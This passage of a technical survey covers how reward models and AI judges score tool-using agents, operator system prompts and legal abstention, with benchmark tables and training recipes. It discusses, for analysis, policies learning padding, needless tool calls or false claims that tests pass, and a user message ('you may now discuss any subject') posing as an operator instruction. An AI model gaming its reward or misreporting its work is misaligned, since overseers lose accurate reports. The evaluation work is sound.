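| ToolPRM-GRPO | 84.7 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 78.6 |

The columns are the four tool-use benchmarks that supplied the tasks. ToolPRM-GRPO, a small model trained for this job with reinforcement learning, has the best average, but its lead comes from BFCL, one of the two benchmarks whose data Li, Yao and colleagues also used to train it, though they kept the training and test instructions separate. Both large judges did better on GTA and ToolTalk, which ToolPRM-GRPO had not trained on. Their scores below 50% on BFCL are odd, since GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku were among the three models that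 had checked the labels. Until someone explains those scores, the average is weak evidence that a specialized model beats a strong judge.

Math-Shepherd and three other general process reward models averaged between 49% and 53% accuracy, about the same as guessing. They were trained to score steps in mathematics or web browsing, so the result shows poor transfer between kinds of step and isn't direct evidence about models trained on chat. When Li, Yao and colleagues used different scorers to choose among eight candidates, scorers with accuracy below 50% often made the agent perform worse than it did without any selection.

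### Judging whole trajectories

An agent run can fail even when every tool call is valid, for example because the agent ignored a change to the budget or reported results that no tool returned. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests for such failures with Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of full trajectories. About 70% of the trajectories are ordinary agent runs. The researchers made the rest by inserting errors, sometimes editing only the text the user sees and leaving the calls and results unchanged. Language models scored the candidates and confirmed the preferred one in each pair. In an audit of 291 pairs, two people agreed well (Cohen's kappa of 0.71 to 0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

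The table shows the average over the benchmark's seven parts and the results for four of them. Random guessing would score 50% throughout, because Wang and colleagues averaged each judge's results over both orders.

| Scorer | How it scores | Average (%) | Hard multi-turn planning (%) | Error recovery (%) | Safety refusal (%) | Irrelevant or missing tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | Judge | 69.96 | 68.77 | 73.75 | 55.88 | 63.73 |
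| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Reward model | 69.21 | 65.03 | 69.78 | 58.53 | 66.91 |
| GPT-5 | Judge | 68.54 | 45.82 | 69.39 | 84.80 | 69.73 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | Reward model | 66.96 | 66.23 | 67.05 | 54.90 | 62.91 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Reward model | 66.46 | 61.44 | 75.35 | 56.86 | 65.45 |
| RRM-32B | Judge trained to compare answers | 66.45 | 62.10 | 67.15 | 60.30 | 61.15 |

The sampling error on the averages is about ±3 points, so the order of these scorers means little. None of them had trained specifically on agent trajectories. The gap between GPT-5 and the reward models on safety refusals is too large to be sampling error, even though that part has only 51 pairs and an error of up to 14 points. The reward models did little better than chance at judging whether an agent had properly refused a harmful request. Length may have contributed, since the rejected trajectories in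 this part average 2,233 tokens and the chosen ones 1,219.

Elsewhere the chosen and rejected trajectories have nearly equal average lengths, because Wang and colleagues designed them so that a reward model could not identify the right one by length or format. The benchmark therefore cannot measure a preference for padding. Their method of editing only the visible text would work well for measuring that preference if the edits inserted padding instead of errors.

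Wang and colleagues found that when no tool was relevant, judges often marked down an agent that answered directly and preferred one that made needless calls. They call this "effort bias" but do not say how often it occurred. Judges also gave credit for repeating a failed call without changing it. A policy trained on such scores could learn to make calls that don't help with the task.

Accuracy falls on the longest inputs, but the pattern depends on how one measures length. Wang and colleagues report fairly stable accuracy below 4,000 tokens and a sharp drop above 32,000, where several scorers did worse than chance. The drop was steepest for judges, which read both trajectories together. Counted in turns, the reward models suffered more:

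| Turns | Judges (%) | Reward models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2 | 56.8 |
| 6–15 | 62.5 | 58.0 |
| 16–20 | 71.8 | 64.8 |
| 21–30 | 64.2 | 57.8 |
| 31 or more | 65.8 | 52.0 |

Neither result isolates the effect of length. The shortest trajectories come mostly from the part of the benchmark about irrelevant tools, which is hard for other reasons. No trajectory is longer than 29,622 tokens, so an input can exceed 32,000 only when it combines two unusually long ones, which must be rare. A cleaner experiment would add harmless, successful steps to the same pair of trajectories and measure the length at which the scorer changes its choice.

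Even a mediocre scorer can help when it is used only to choose among attempts. Wang and colleagues had an agent attempt each task in a version of BFCL four times. Choosing at random scored 49.32, and always choosing the best attempt would have scored 61.47. Choosing with Skywork-Reward-V2 raised the score to 52.13, about a quarter of the possible gain, and choosing with Qwen-Plus raised it to 55.14, about half.

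### What tests leave unscored

Developers of coding agents have a good reply to much of this. They often train on tests that pass or fail, so a chat-trained scorer never has to decide whether the code works. Tool use allows similar checks. Li, Tu and colleagues describe a recent shift from imitating good runs to reinforcement learning with such verifiable rewards, and they labelled their own training pairs with a rule of this kind. It compares each correct call with the agent's call of the same name and computes

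matching arguments / all distinct argument names in the two calls,

then averages over the correct calls. If a booking should have a restaurant, a time and six people, and the agent gets only the number of people wrong, it scores 2/3. The wrong number of calls, or a duplicate call, scores zero.

A rule that checks only tool calls ignores everything the agent says. If no call is needed and the agent makes none, it scores 1, whether its reply is helpful, padded or false. Code tests ignore the agent's report too. An agent that leaves a bug and admits that two tests still fail gets the same zero as one that leaves the bug and claims everything works. Training therefore doesn't favor the honest report. Tests also don't penalize a chatty code comment, which stays in the file for every later reader.

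An unscored message does not become neutral. The policy starts with whatever manner its earlier chat training gave it, and tests provide no direct pressure to change. GRPO, which Li, Tu and colleagues used, gives every token in an attempt the same credit:

credit = (attempt's reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If one attempt in four passes, its padding receives the same credit as its fix. If padding is unrelated to passing, the credit it receives should roughly cancel out over many tasks, but that won't remove the padding.

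Adding a chat-trained score to grade the prose can make matters worse, even at a small weight. Suppose the reward is 1 for passing plus a tenth of the chat score, and padding raises the chat score by 0.4. If four attempts all pass and one is padded, the padding adds 0.04 to that attempt's reward.

| Group of four attempts | Rewards | Credit for the last attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Only the last one passes, with equal chat scores | 0, 0, 0, 1 | +1.73 |
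| All pass, and the last one is padded | 1, 1, 1, 1.04 | +1.73 |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives a padded attempt as much credit as it gives the only attempt that works. Without the division, the only working attempt would get 0.75 and the padded one 0.03. This problem arises whenever all the attempts pass, which becomes more common as the agent improves. A team that mixes the two kinds of reward should check what distinguishes the attempts that received the most credit in groups where every attempt passed.

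### Scorers that check the evidence

A scorer can also use tools itself. *OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model to search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature before choosing between two long factual answers. For each training pair, a language model answered a question once with a reference document and once without it, and the answer written with the document counted as better.

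OpenReward chose correctly in 91.33% of test pairs built the same way as its training pairs. Claude Opus 4.1, the best judge that was only prompted to use tools, scored 63.23%. Part of the difference could come from learning what document-based answers look like, but another model trained on the same pairs without tools reached only 68.00%, so searching seems to matter. On two outside benchmarks, OpenReward averaged 78.54%, almost the same as the 78.14% of a rival without tools.

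The model stopped searching and guessed when Hu and colleagues rewarded only correct verdicts. It searched far too much when they rewarded suitable tool use regardless of the verdict, so they settled on giving credit for tool use only when the verdict was correct.

Hu and colleagues did not test the approach on coding agents, but it would suit them. A scorer that could run the tests and read the changed files could check an agent's report against what happened. It could then mark down a false claim that all tests pass, which a pass-or-fail reward ignores. The scorer would still need comparisons made by people who supervise agents to learn which true statements are worth including.

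## Scoring under an operator's system prompt

An operator can use the system prompt to give a model a persona, limit its topics, cap answer length, forbid markdown, list requests to refuse, or require it to answer only from supplied documents. Someone who compares two responses without seeing these rules will often prefer the one that breaks them.

Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected real system prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store and Hugging Face's HuggingChat, where people publish their own assistants. One prompt sets up an assistant that writes sales emails in a neutral tone, addresses one prospect at a time and avoids other topics. Another creates Carlos the Duck, who communicates only in quacks and descriptions of his movements. If a user orders Carlos to speak English, he should still quack rather than reply with a fluent, informative paragraph. The prompts contained an average of 5.1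 *guardrails*, which Mu and colleagues define as instructions that a response clearly passes or fails.

### A billing assistant that declines

Suppose a broadband company's system prompt limits its assistant to billing and tells it to send other questions to technical support. A customer writes that the router drops its connection every evening. One response gives six sensible steps for fixing the router. The other reads:

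"I can only help with billing here, but technical support can test your line. I can check whether you're due a credit for the dropouts."

The company wants the second response. It may have good reasons, for instance that its routers need different steps or that support has to log each fault. A generic scorer would probably score the six steps higher because they answer the question. In this invented example, adding the system prompt to the scorer's input cuts the full answer's lead from 3.0 points to 1.6, which still ranks the wrong response first.

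Suppose the policy already declines correctly 95% of the time. At the optimum of training with β = 1, the gap of 1.6 multiplies the odds of a full answer by about 5, so the share of full answers rises from 5% to 21%. At β = 0.1, the policy would almost always answer in full. Best-of-16 selection would also do harm, even without training. It would return a full answer whenever the original policy's 16 samples include one, which happens 56% of the time. The company would then get off-topic answers more than ten times as often as without the scorer.

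A test of this rule should also include questions that the assistant ought to answer, because a scorer can go wrong in the other direction and reward refusals whenever the prompt mentions a limit. Crossing two prompts with two questions gives four cases:

| System prompt | Question | Better response |
|---|---|---|
| Billing only | Router fault | Decline and redirect |
| Billing only | Unexpected charge | Answer |
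| General support | Router fault | Answer |
| General support | Unexpected charge | Answer |

A scorer that always prefers the full answer is right in three of the four cases, so it can average 75% without ever applying the rule. The team should report the first row separately.

### How the scorer loses the prompt

The pipeline may drop the system prompt before scoring. *RM-OPD* (2026), which trains judges, prints a template with places for the conversation and the two responses but no separate place for a system prompt, so the judge receives one only if the pipeline includes it in the conversation. The template instructs the judge to use whichever criteria suit the question, such as correctness, helpfulness or clarity. According to *LegalRewardBench* (2026), reward models that output only a score typically take an instruction and a response directly. If a developer fills the instruction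 field with only the user's message, the model scores the response without the system prompt and the developer sees no error.

The pipeline may also cut the input to fit a maximum length. If it cuts from the beginning, it removes the system prompt first and keeps the response, so the scores look normal. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, used a limit of 4,096 tokens and excluded the 27 of 400 test pairs that exceeded it. A benchmark can reasonably leave out long examples, but a training run has to score the responses it generates, including those under the longest system prompts.

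Finally, the scorer's general preferences may outweigh the rule even when it receives the whole prompt. Or it may apply the rule when the rule stands alone but miss it in a longer prompt, as Ghate and colleagues found with long user profiles. A team can separate these faults by scoring the same two responses three times. The score gaps below are invented, and a positive gap means the full answer about the router scored higher.

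| Fault | No system prompt | Scope rule alone | Full production prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt dropped | +3.0 | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| Prompt cut for length | +3.0 | −0.8 | +3.0 |
| Rule outweighed | +3.0 | +1.6 | +1.6 |
| Rule missed among other text | +3.0 | −0.8 | +2.4 |

If the software cuts only part of the prompt, the remaining text can still shift the score gap, so the result may look like a missed rule. The surest check is to convert the tokens that reach the network back into text and read them. A better scorer is needed only when the rule was missed or outweighed. A dropped prompt is a pipeline bug, and a cut prompt can be fixed by raising the input limit or shortening the prompt.

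### Off-the-shelf scorers with system prompts

The best direct measurements come from 2024. In *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) built a dataset that pairs each user request with several system prompts. They suspected that open models followed new system prompts poorly because developers had trained them with one generic line, such as "You are a helpful assistant". A reward model likewise learns nothing from a system prompt that never varies.

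Lee and colleagues started with 107 descriptions of what a reader might value, grouped under style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. For each of about 66,000 requests, GPT-4 Turbo wrote three new combinations of values, turned each into a system prompt and answered the request with that prompt in place. In one example, a user wants a Python function that reports which of two strings is longer. The system prompt describes readers who know basic programming, and asks for several solutions and attention to the ethics of code.

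The result is the Multifaceted Collection, which also contains one comparison per request. The chosen answer follows the system prompt in the input, and the rejected answer follows one of the other two system prompts. Lee and colleagues built a separate test set, Multifaceted Bench, from 315 requests with three system prompts each. Human annotators checked the 945 items, and 921 remained after weak ones were removed.

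Pitis and colleagues turned this test set into 918 comparisons by pairing answers to the same request. The scorer has to choose the answer written for the system prompt it is given. The last column of the table gives estimated net flips (correct flips minus wrong-way flips), as for the RPR data.

| Scorer | No system prompt (%) | With system prompt (%) | Net flips (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM (13B) | 50.2 | 65.5 | 31 |
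| Mistral RM (7B) | 51.6 | 67.9 | 36 |
| Prometheus-2 (7B) | 57.3 | 64.4 | 29 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (8B) | 49.6 | 61.6 | 23 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 50.6 | 68.7 | 37 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.1 | 64.0 | 28 |

The system prompt helped every scorer modestly. UltraRM and Mistral RM had net flips of 31 to 36% here, compared with 50 to 55% on RPR scenarios. The two reward models again did about as well as GPT-4 Turbo, so using a general judge of that period would not have solved the problem. The comparisons share about 300 requests, so the sampling error is between 3 and 6 points and the order of the scorers means little. Prometheus-2 scored 57.3% without a system prompt, which is hard to explain because nothing in the input indicates which answer is right. Its net flips are therefore less certain than those of the other scorers.

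The data may explain some of the shortfall. An RPR context names one quality, while these system prompts combine several, and an answer written for one prompt may suit another almost as well. Pitis and colleagues note that Lee and colleagues did not design the set for such comparisons, and report no human accuracy for it. People reached 95 to 97% on RPR. If they reached only 75% here, the scorers would be close to human accuracy.

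Scores on ordinary benchmarks would hardly show that a reward model was missing the system prompt. Pitis and colleagues wrote a short context for each part of RewardBench, much as an operator who knows the field might. Adding it raised UltraRM's accuracy by 2.2 points and Mistral RM's by 1.5, and lowered GPT-4 Turbo's by 0.3.

All these scorers are now old, and no one appears to have published the same test for current ones. Newer work uses system prompts in other ways. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues used a system prompt to make a model write subtle factual errors, which served as wrong answers. *SyRuP* (2026) trains on pairs whose rejected answer follows a different system prompt, but its benchmarks measure the responses a policy then generates. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, also test generated responses, measuring how well OpenAI's models follow the company's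 published rules.

The Multifaceted prompts also differ from most operators' prompts in that they describe what a particular reader values, and few of them would tell a model to decline a reasonable question. A scorer could do well on this set and still prefer the response that gives six steps for the router.

### What RealGuardrails implies about training

In RealGuardrails, Mu and colleagues test rules of that kind on policies rather than reward models. They based 14 system prompts on real ones and wrote 239 user messages that either fit the rules or conflict with them. In one case, a user asks the sales-email assistant for a message to Apple's chief executive about cancelling a subscription. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote the email, while GPT-4o said it was there to help with sales emails and asked for a product and a prospect. Another 504 cases fill the conversation with examples of an unrelated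 task, such as translation, to draw the model away from its instructions.

GPT-4o judged the responses using a separate prompt for each assistant, which highlighted that assistant's guardrails. Its judgments matched the researchers' labels for 94% of 134 responses. This is evidence that a judge can check an operator's rules once someone has picked them out, although the researchers who wrote the cases also supplied the labels.

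Policies could follow a few rules at once but not many. In a separate test, Mu and colleagues added between 1 and 20 conditional rules to the system prompt of a text adventure game, and every model's pass rate fell towards zero as the number grew. Compounding explains part of the drop. A policy that follows each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, will follow all of five rules 77% of the time and all of twenty rules 36% of the time. The fall to nearly zero suggests that each rule also became harder to follow as more were added.

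Reward models may not have caused these failures. A policy can break a rule because training rewarded the wrong response or because the policy failed to find the rule while writing. The reasoning model o3-mini improved most in tests that required finding a relevant instruction among distractions, and less in tests where a user's message conflicted with the rules, which is where a reward for general helpfulness would do the most harm.

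In the training experiments, supervised training on better examples brought modest gains, and adding DPO brought large gains on some benchmarks. The DPO data held about 30,000 pairs from three sources, in which the rejected response usually followed the instructions less well. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which its developers had already trained extensively, beat GPT-4o mini on every benchmark in the study. Training on comparisons that favour the response that follows the prompt can therefore change a policy's behaviour considerably, and Llama's original training had left room for improvement.

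The pairs don't isolate obedience, however. In one third of them, GPT-4o wrote the chosen response and a much weaker model, Mistral 7B, wrote the rejected one, so the policy could improve by learning GPT-4o's general habits. The Multifaceted pairs, another third, are less confounded because the same model wrote both responses. Scoring preference reversal pairs with the DPO policy's log-probability ratios would test whether such training produces a good *scorer*.

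### Answering only from supplied documents

Operators in law, medicine and finance often want answers based only on documents that the system retrieves and places in the prompt. If the documents do not contain the answer, the model should abstain. As with the billing assistant, a reward model comparing a full answer with a short refusal cannot determine which is better without the context.

Franzone and colleagues first tested scorers on ContextualJudgeBench, a set of comparisons with supplied documents from many fields. The reward model Skywork-Reward-8B preferred answering to refusing in 70% of pairs when the documents contained the answer and in 98% when they did not, so it preferred a justified refusal in only 2%. Each figure seems to come from about 50 pairs, but 2% is far too low to be chance. The two groups contain different questions and responses, so the wording of the refusals may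 explain some of the difference. General language models of up to 9 billion parameters, not yet trained for this task, preferred a justified refusal in 20 to 36% of pairs, as measured by the probability they gave each response.

For the legal test, Franzone and colleagues paired each of 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria with sets of ten passages. Some sets included the passage that answers the question, and others left out that passage and everything else from the same topic. Four language models answered from the passages, and another model labelled the results. When the passages are sufficient, the better response is the one that does better on the first of these criteria where the two differ: attempting an answer, being supported by the passages, being correct and being complete. When the passages are insufficient, abstaining ranks above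 any attempt to answer.

The resulting benchmark has 1,220 pairs. It is also called LegalRewardBench but is separate from the one cited above. In 957 of the pairs, one response answers and the other abstains, and the answer is better in 610 of those. A scorer that ignored the passages and always preferred the answer would therefore get 64% of the 957 pairs right.

Length also caused a problem, because abstentions averaged about 11 tokens and the competing answers about 100. Franzone and colleagues mostly used language models as scorers, and the usual score is the sum of the token log-probabilities, which falls with every token. A 100-token answer with an average log-probability of −0.22 per token scores −22, while a 12-token refusal averaging −0.69 per token scores higher, at −8.3. Averaging per token favors the answer instead. On the legal benchmark they therefore used the average, and they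 also rewrote refusals and other responses so that both responses in a pair had similar length and structure.

The table shows accuracy on 280 legal pairs after further training with DPO. The general pairs are those of ContextualJudgeBench.

| Training pairs | Gemma 2-2B (%) | Ministral-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8 | 59.3 |
| General | 66.4 | 67.6 |
| Legal | 63.6 | 61.9 |
| General and legal | 65.7 | 66.0 |
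| Legal, length-balanced | 81.1 | 81.8 |
| General and length-balanced legal | 81.4 | 84.9 |

Legal data helped little until the researchers balanced its lengths. The last two rows probably overstate the improvement, because the test pairs had gone through the same rewriting, so a model could learn to recognise the rewritten refusals. The gain was smaller but still substantial on the general test set, where the best version of Ministral-8B rose from 56.8% to 72.7%. Its preference for justified refusals rose from 30% to 78%.

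Some of the improvement carried over to another country's law. On yes-or-no questions about American housing statutes, the untrained Ministral-8B preferred "yes" almost every time, so its accuracy was 100% when the answer was yes and 0.3% when it was no. After training, these figures were 60.7% and 74.2%, so the model had begun to use the statute. On American bar examination questions, accuracy rose by 4.3 points, well within the sampling error.

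Lawyers wrote the questions and reference answers, but all the preference labels came from language models. Relabeling with three other models kept the same preference in 91.7% of the pairs, which shows consistency between models but does not replace a lawyer's check. Franzone and colleagues did not use their scorers to train a policy, so it is unknown whether a policy trained with them would abstain at the right times.

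In their data, the models that wrote the responses abstained correctly 95% of the time when the passages were random, but only about 74% when a search had found passages on a related topic. An operator's search tool will usually return related passages, so a test with random documents would be too easy.

### When the operator should lose

A scorer that rewarded obedience to every system prompt would have a different fault. Suppose a prompt tells the billing assistant to deny that a cancellation fee exists, and a customer asks about the fee. If the model's developer forbids this kind of deception, the honest answer should score higher even though it breaks the operator's instruction.

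A single bonus for following the operator's instructions cannot rank the right response first in both this case and the router question. Suppose a general score gives the full router answer 4 and the polite refusal 1. The refusal ranks first only if its bonus exceeds 3. If the honest answer about the fee scores 4 and the false one 2, the honest answer ranks first only if the bonus for the false one is below 2. No single bonus meets both conditions, so the scorer has to distinguish instructions that should earn the bonus from those that should not.

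OpenAI, which calls operators "developers", publishes a "chain of command" for ranking instructions. As of February 2025, the platform's rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates root-level rules from defaults that developers or users can override. *Introducing the Model Spec* gives the example of a mathematics tutor whose developer allows hints but not solutions. A student who demands the solution should still get a hint, so a scorer that rewards the most complete answer would favor the wrong response.

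Most formatting rules are defaults. The February 2025 guidance covers bullet points, code snippets and voice conversation, and the 2024 introduction already distinguished interactive chat from use by other software. OpenAI last updated the Model Spec on 18 August 2026. The summary of changes in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) covers teenagers, false premises and the model's limits, among other topics, but mentions no change in what developers may override.

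Anthropic likewise distinguishes between instructions from Anthropic itself, operators and users, all of which its model Claude has to weigh. Anthropic's specific guidelines take priority over general helpfulness but may not conflict with its constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Anthropic's system prompts for its own products also leave some choices to the user. Lawfare quotes an instruction in the Claude Opus 4.5 prompt to leave out bullets, headers and bold text whenever the person asks. A scorer therefore needs both the prompt and the user's request to judge whether a response should be formatted or plain.

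These rules describe intended behaviour, and a laboratory's reward models may or may not apply them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude may not always behave as the document describes. A team that builds its own scorer has to turn such rules into labels for particular comparisons:

| Instruction in the system prompt | User's request | Better response |
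|---|---|---|
| Discuss only billing | Fix my router | Declines and redirects |
| Give hints, never solutions | Just tell me the answer | Gives a hint |
| Use lists by default | Please don't use lists | Uses plain paragraphs |
| Use plain text, because the display cannot show markdown | Put it in a table | Gives the content in plain text |
| Deny that there is a cancellation fee | Is there a fee for leaving? | States the fee |

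The rows about lists and tables look alike, but the operator set a preference in one and described a technical limit in the other. Annotators need to see the system prompt to tell these cases apart, and the training data need both. RealGuardrails would not supply examples like the last row, because its conflicts are between the user and the system prompt, and Mu and colleagues assume that the system prompt should win.

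Scoring obedience and usefulness separately makes such conflicts easier to inspect. *HIPO* (2026) uses a judge with two prompts, one for scoring compliance with the system prompt and one for scoring usefulness to the user, and trains the policy with constrained reinforcement learning. Such methods generally maximise one reward while keeping another above a threshold. If the threshold applies only to the average, a policy can meet it by obeying easy rules and breaking hard ones, so compliance needs to be checked for each kind of rule. The judge must also exclude instructions that the operator had no right to give, because otherwise the assistant that denies the fee gets a full compliance score.

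A rule of precedence works only if the scorer can identify who wrote each instruction. Lee and colleagues put the system prompt and the user's request together in the user's turn, and Mu and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1's published template adds the system prompt to the start of the conversation without marking it. In these formats, a customer who types "you may now discuss any subject" produces text that looks much like an operator's instruction. A team can test for this by placing that sentence first in the system prompt and then in the customer's message, with the same two responses to the router question. The scorer should rate the full answer higher in the first case and the refusal higher in the second.

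## Training a reward model on the context

A reward model that receives the operator's system prompt and still ranks the forbidden answer first needs training pairs in which the context decides the winner. The usual recipe has this order:

1. Write the context into the reward model's input, in the wording and position that the training run will use.
2. Collect preference reversal pairs, with annotators judging under the conditions each context describes.
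3. Mix in ordinary comparisons with a neutral context, so that the model keeps its general judgement when the context has no bearing.
4. Train with the Bradley-Terry loss, normally starting from an existing reward model.
5. Repeat the reversal test on prompts and contexts absent from the training data, and run an ordinary benchmark to check for lost accuracy.

The second step is the one that forces the model to use the context. With m for the model's standing preference and d for the effect of the context, as in the reversal test, a pair's two comparisons together have the loss

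−log σ(d + m) − log σ(d − m).

A context-blind model has d = 0, so its lowest possible loss is 1.39, at m = 0. Only a larger d can reduce the loss further, and at d = 2 it is 0.25. In ordinary comparisons, where the same response wins in every context, the model can reduce the loss just as well by raising m.

### Splitting the error in two

Pitis and colleagues justify this approach with a bound on the error in a score gap. Let z stand for a possible context, p(z) for its true probability given the prompt, and Δ(z) for the true gap between two responses in that context. The reward model has its own versions, q(z) and D(z). If both the true gap and the model's gap are averages over contexts, the error is

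Σ p(z)Δ(z) − Σ q(z)D(z).

Adding and subtracting Σ p(z)D(z) turns this into

Σ p(z)[Δ(z) − D(z)] + Σ D(z)[p(z) − q(z)].

The size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes, so

|error| ≤ Σ p(z)|Δ(z) − D(z)| + Σ |D(z)| |p(z) − q(z)|.

The first sum is the error the model makes when it has the right context, and the second is the error from inferring the wrong context.

In the earlier invented example, the true gap for markdown was +0.85 on a screen and −2.94 over the telephone. Suppose a reward model predicts gaps of +0.80 and −1.90 when it is given the setting. If a telephone request contains no sign of the setting, and the model scores it as if a screen were 90% likely, the predicted gap is 0.9 × 0.80 − 0.1 × 1.90 = +0.53. This is 3.47 above the true gap. Of that error, 1.04 comes from the model's underestimate of the telephone penalty and 2.43 from treating the setting as probably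 a screen.

A deployer usually knows the setting, and writing it into the input removes the second sum, provided the model takes the setting as given. In the example, the error falls to 1.04 and the gap becomes −1.90, which has the right sign. In general, the ranking is correct whenever the remaining error, which only better training can reduce, is smaller than the true gap.

The bound describes an idealised scorer. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that standard training never learns an explicit q, and the Borda-count result of Siththaranjan and colleagues shows that Bradley-Terry training does not simply average scores over hidden contexts. A deployer also rarely knows everything that matters. For example, the deployer of a voice product can include in the reward model's input that the user is listening, but not whether the user is driving.

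A more detailed context makes responses easier to judge but is harder to infer. At the extreme, a context could name the preferred response, and inferring that context would be as hard as writing the answer. Pitis and colleagues conjecture that the trade-off is smooth. Their model chose the preferred response in 98.5% of cases when given a one-sentence criterion, 96.2% when given a description of the user's situation, and 80.3% when given a general user profile. The labels may account for part of the drop to 80.3%, because GPT-4 Turbo decided what each simulated user would prefer.

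### CARM, a reward model trained on reversals

CARM is a context-aware reward model from 2024. Pitis and colleagues started with Mistral RM, an open reward model with 7 billion parameters. Their input template begins with a request for a response that would earn the highest score from a reasonable person "given the following criteria or context", followed by the context and the conversation. They use a shorter template when there is no context.

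The training set had about 34,000 comparisons. RPR, the dataset of reversal pairs, supplied 10,167 comparisons with criteria and the same number with scenarios, and UltraFeedback supplied 13,333 ordinary ones. Each ordinary comparison received a random general context, such as "Overall quality", a sentence about a general-purpose assistant, or "N/A". Training takes little compute because it made one pass through the data and adjusted only small matrices added to the model (LoRA).

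For each prompt, Pitis and colleagues drew one of the two criteria and one of the two scenarios at random. If the draws were independent, CARM's training data included a win for each response on only about half of the prompts. The reversals still worked because neither response had an advantage across the whole dataset. A team with only a few hundred pairs of responses should probably train on both contexts for each pair, so that every pair appears with both labels.

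The table shows accuracy when the scorer receives the context. Pitis and colleagues also applied the recipe to a 2-billion-parameter reward model built on Gemma.

| Test | Mistral RM (%) | After training: CARM (%) | Gemma 2B (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPR criteria | 86.7 | 98.5 | 76.1 | 96.8 |
| RPR scenarios | 74.9 | 96.2 | 65.5 | 90.9 |
| System prompts (Multifaceted Bench) | 67.9 | 78.7 | 59.7 | 68.1 |

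For CARM, net flips rose from 73% to 97% of pairs with criteria, from 50% to 92% with scenarios, and from 36% to 57% with system prompts. The trained 2B model beat the untrained 7B model on both RPR tests and matched it on system prompts, so training on the right data can let a small scorer replace a larger one.

Training did little harm to general judgement. Without context, CARM agreed with Chatbot Arena voters 77.2% of the time, compared with 77.6% for Mistral RM, and its RewardBench accuracy rose from 81.8% to 83.8%.

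CARM was weaker when an instruction should have overturned a strong preference. When the context asked for examples of bad answers, its agreement with Arena voters fell only to 51.8%. By the earlier formula, the instruction reversed about 47% of CARM's rankings, compared with 23% for Mistral RM and 77% for the 70B Llama 3 judge. Both responses in an RPR pair are meant to be good, so the training included few cases where the context had to overcome a strong existing preference. A team whose scorer strongly favours lists should therefore include training pairs where the list would win easily on a screen but must lose over the telephone.

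### Which comparisons to train on

Pitis and colleagues repeated the training with other mixtures. The Preference Collection is a large set of comparisons with written criteria. It was made in the same way as Preference Bench, where a scorer can usually pick the winner without seeing the criterion. The Multifaceted Collection is Lee and colleagues' set of system-prompt comparisons.

| Further training data for Mistral RM | RPR scenarios (%) | System prompts (%) | RewardBench with contexts (%) |
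|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9 | 67.9 | 83.3 |
| Preference Collection | 79.8 | 64.1 | 87.0 |
| Preference Collection, Multifaceted and UltraFeedback | 86.1 | 84.7 | 86.2 |
| RPR and UltraFeedback (CARM) | 96.2 | 78.7 | 87.1 |
| All four | 96.2 | 86.3 | 87.4 |

Training on 40,000 comparisons with mostly inert criteria lowered accuracy on system prompts by 3.8 points. The drop is small enough to be partly chance, but the training clearly brought no gain there. This isn't visible in the RewardBench scores, which rose by about the same amount with every mixture.

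Training on reversal data for one kind of context also helps with other kinds, but less than training on those kinds directly. CARM, which was not trained on the Multifaceted data, gained 10.8 points on system prompts, while the mixture that included those data gained 16.8. On scenarios, the Multifaceted mixture gained 11.2 points and CARM gained 21.3. A team can expect public reversal data to help with its own context, and pairs from its own product to help considerably more.

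GPT-4 Turbo wrote the contexts and responses in both datasets, which may explain some of these gains. A model can learn how GPT-4 Turbo expresses a preference, which may differ from how an operator writes a rule. The RPR conversations are also single-turn and mostly English. CARM's 98.5% slightly exceeds the human score of 97%, so the test can no longer separate good scorers.

The Arena comparisons use real votes, which are a harder check. GPT-4 first guessed a context from the prompt and the two responses. With this context, CARM agreed with voters 78.1% of the time and Mistral RM 79.3%, so the training brought no benefit. When GPT-4 instead wrote the context after seeing the vote, agreement was 90.9% for CARM and 85.9% for Mistral RM. That context can hint at the answer, so the result shows that CARM uses a helpful context better, but not that one will be available.

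Some laboratories do have comparisons that people made under varied system prompts. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models describes annotators who wrote their own system prompts, held conversations under them and judged how consistently the model followed them. Meta used these comparisons to train both its reward model and its policy. But no large laboratory appears to have published a reversal test of a reward model trained this way. Pitis and colleagues did not train a policy with CARM, so its effect on generated responses is unknown.

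### Adding attention to the loss

Reversal pairs are expensive, so Dou and colleagues tried to get more out of ordinary comparisons. They had found that a reward model lost little accuracy when they deleted most of the conversation. Their method, AttnRM, adds two terms to the loss to try to make the model attend to the part they had deleted.

Dou and colleagues first divide each long conversation into ten equal segments, and GPT-4o marks the ones relevant to judging the responses. Training then computes two quantities over the tokens in those segments. Z is the average attention score that the final token gives them, and J is the standard deviation of the scores. The new loss is

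Bradley-Terry loss − (β/2)(Z for chosen + Z for rejected) + (γ/2)(J for chosen + J for rejected),

with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2. The Z terms reward attention to the relevant text. The J terms penalise putting all of it on a few tokens.

As printed, Z uses the raw attention scores, before softmax turns them into weights that add up to 1. Adding the same amount to every token's raw score would raise Z without changing the weights, so the loss does not strictly require attention to shift. In practice, though, the context's share of attention, averaged over the network's layers, rose from about 14% to about 33% on a sample from another benchmark.

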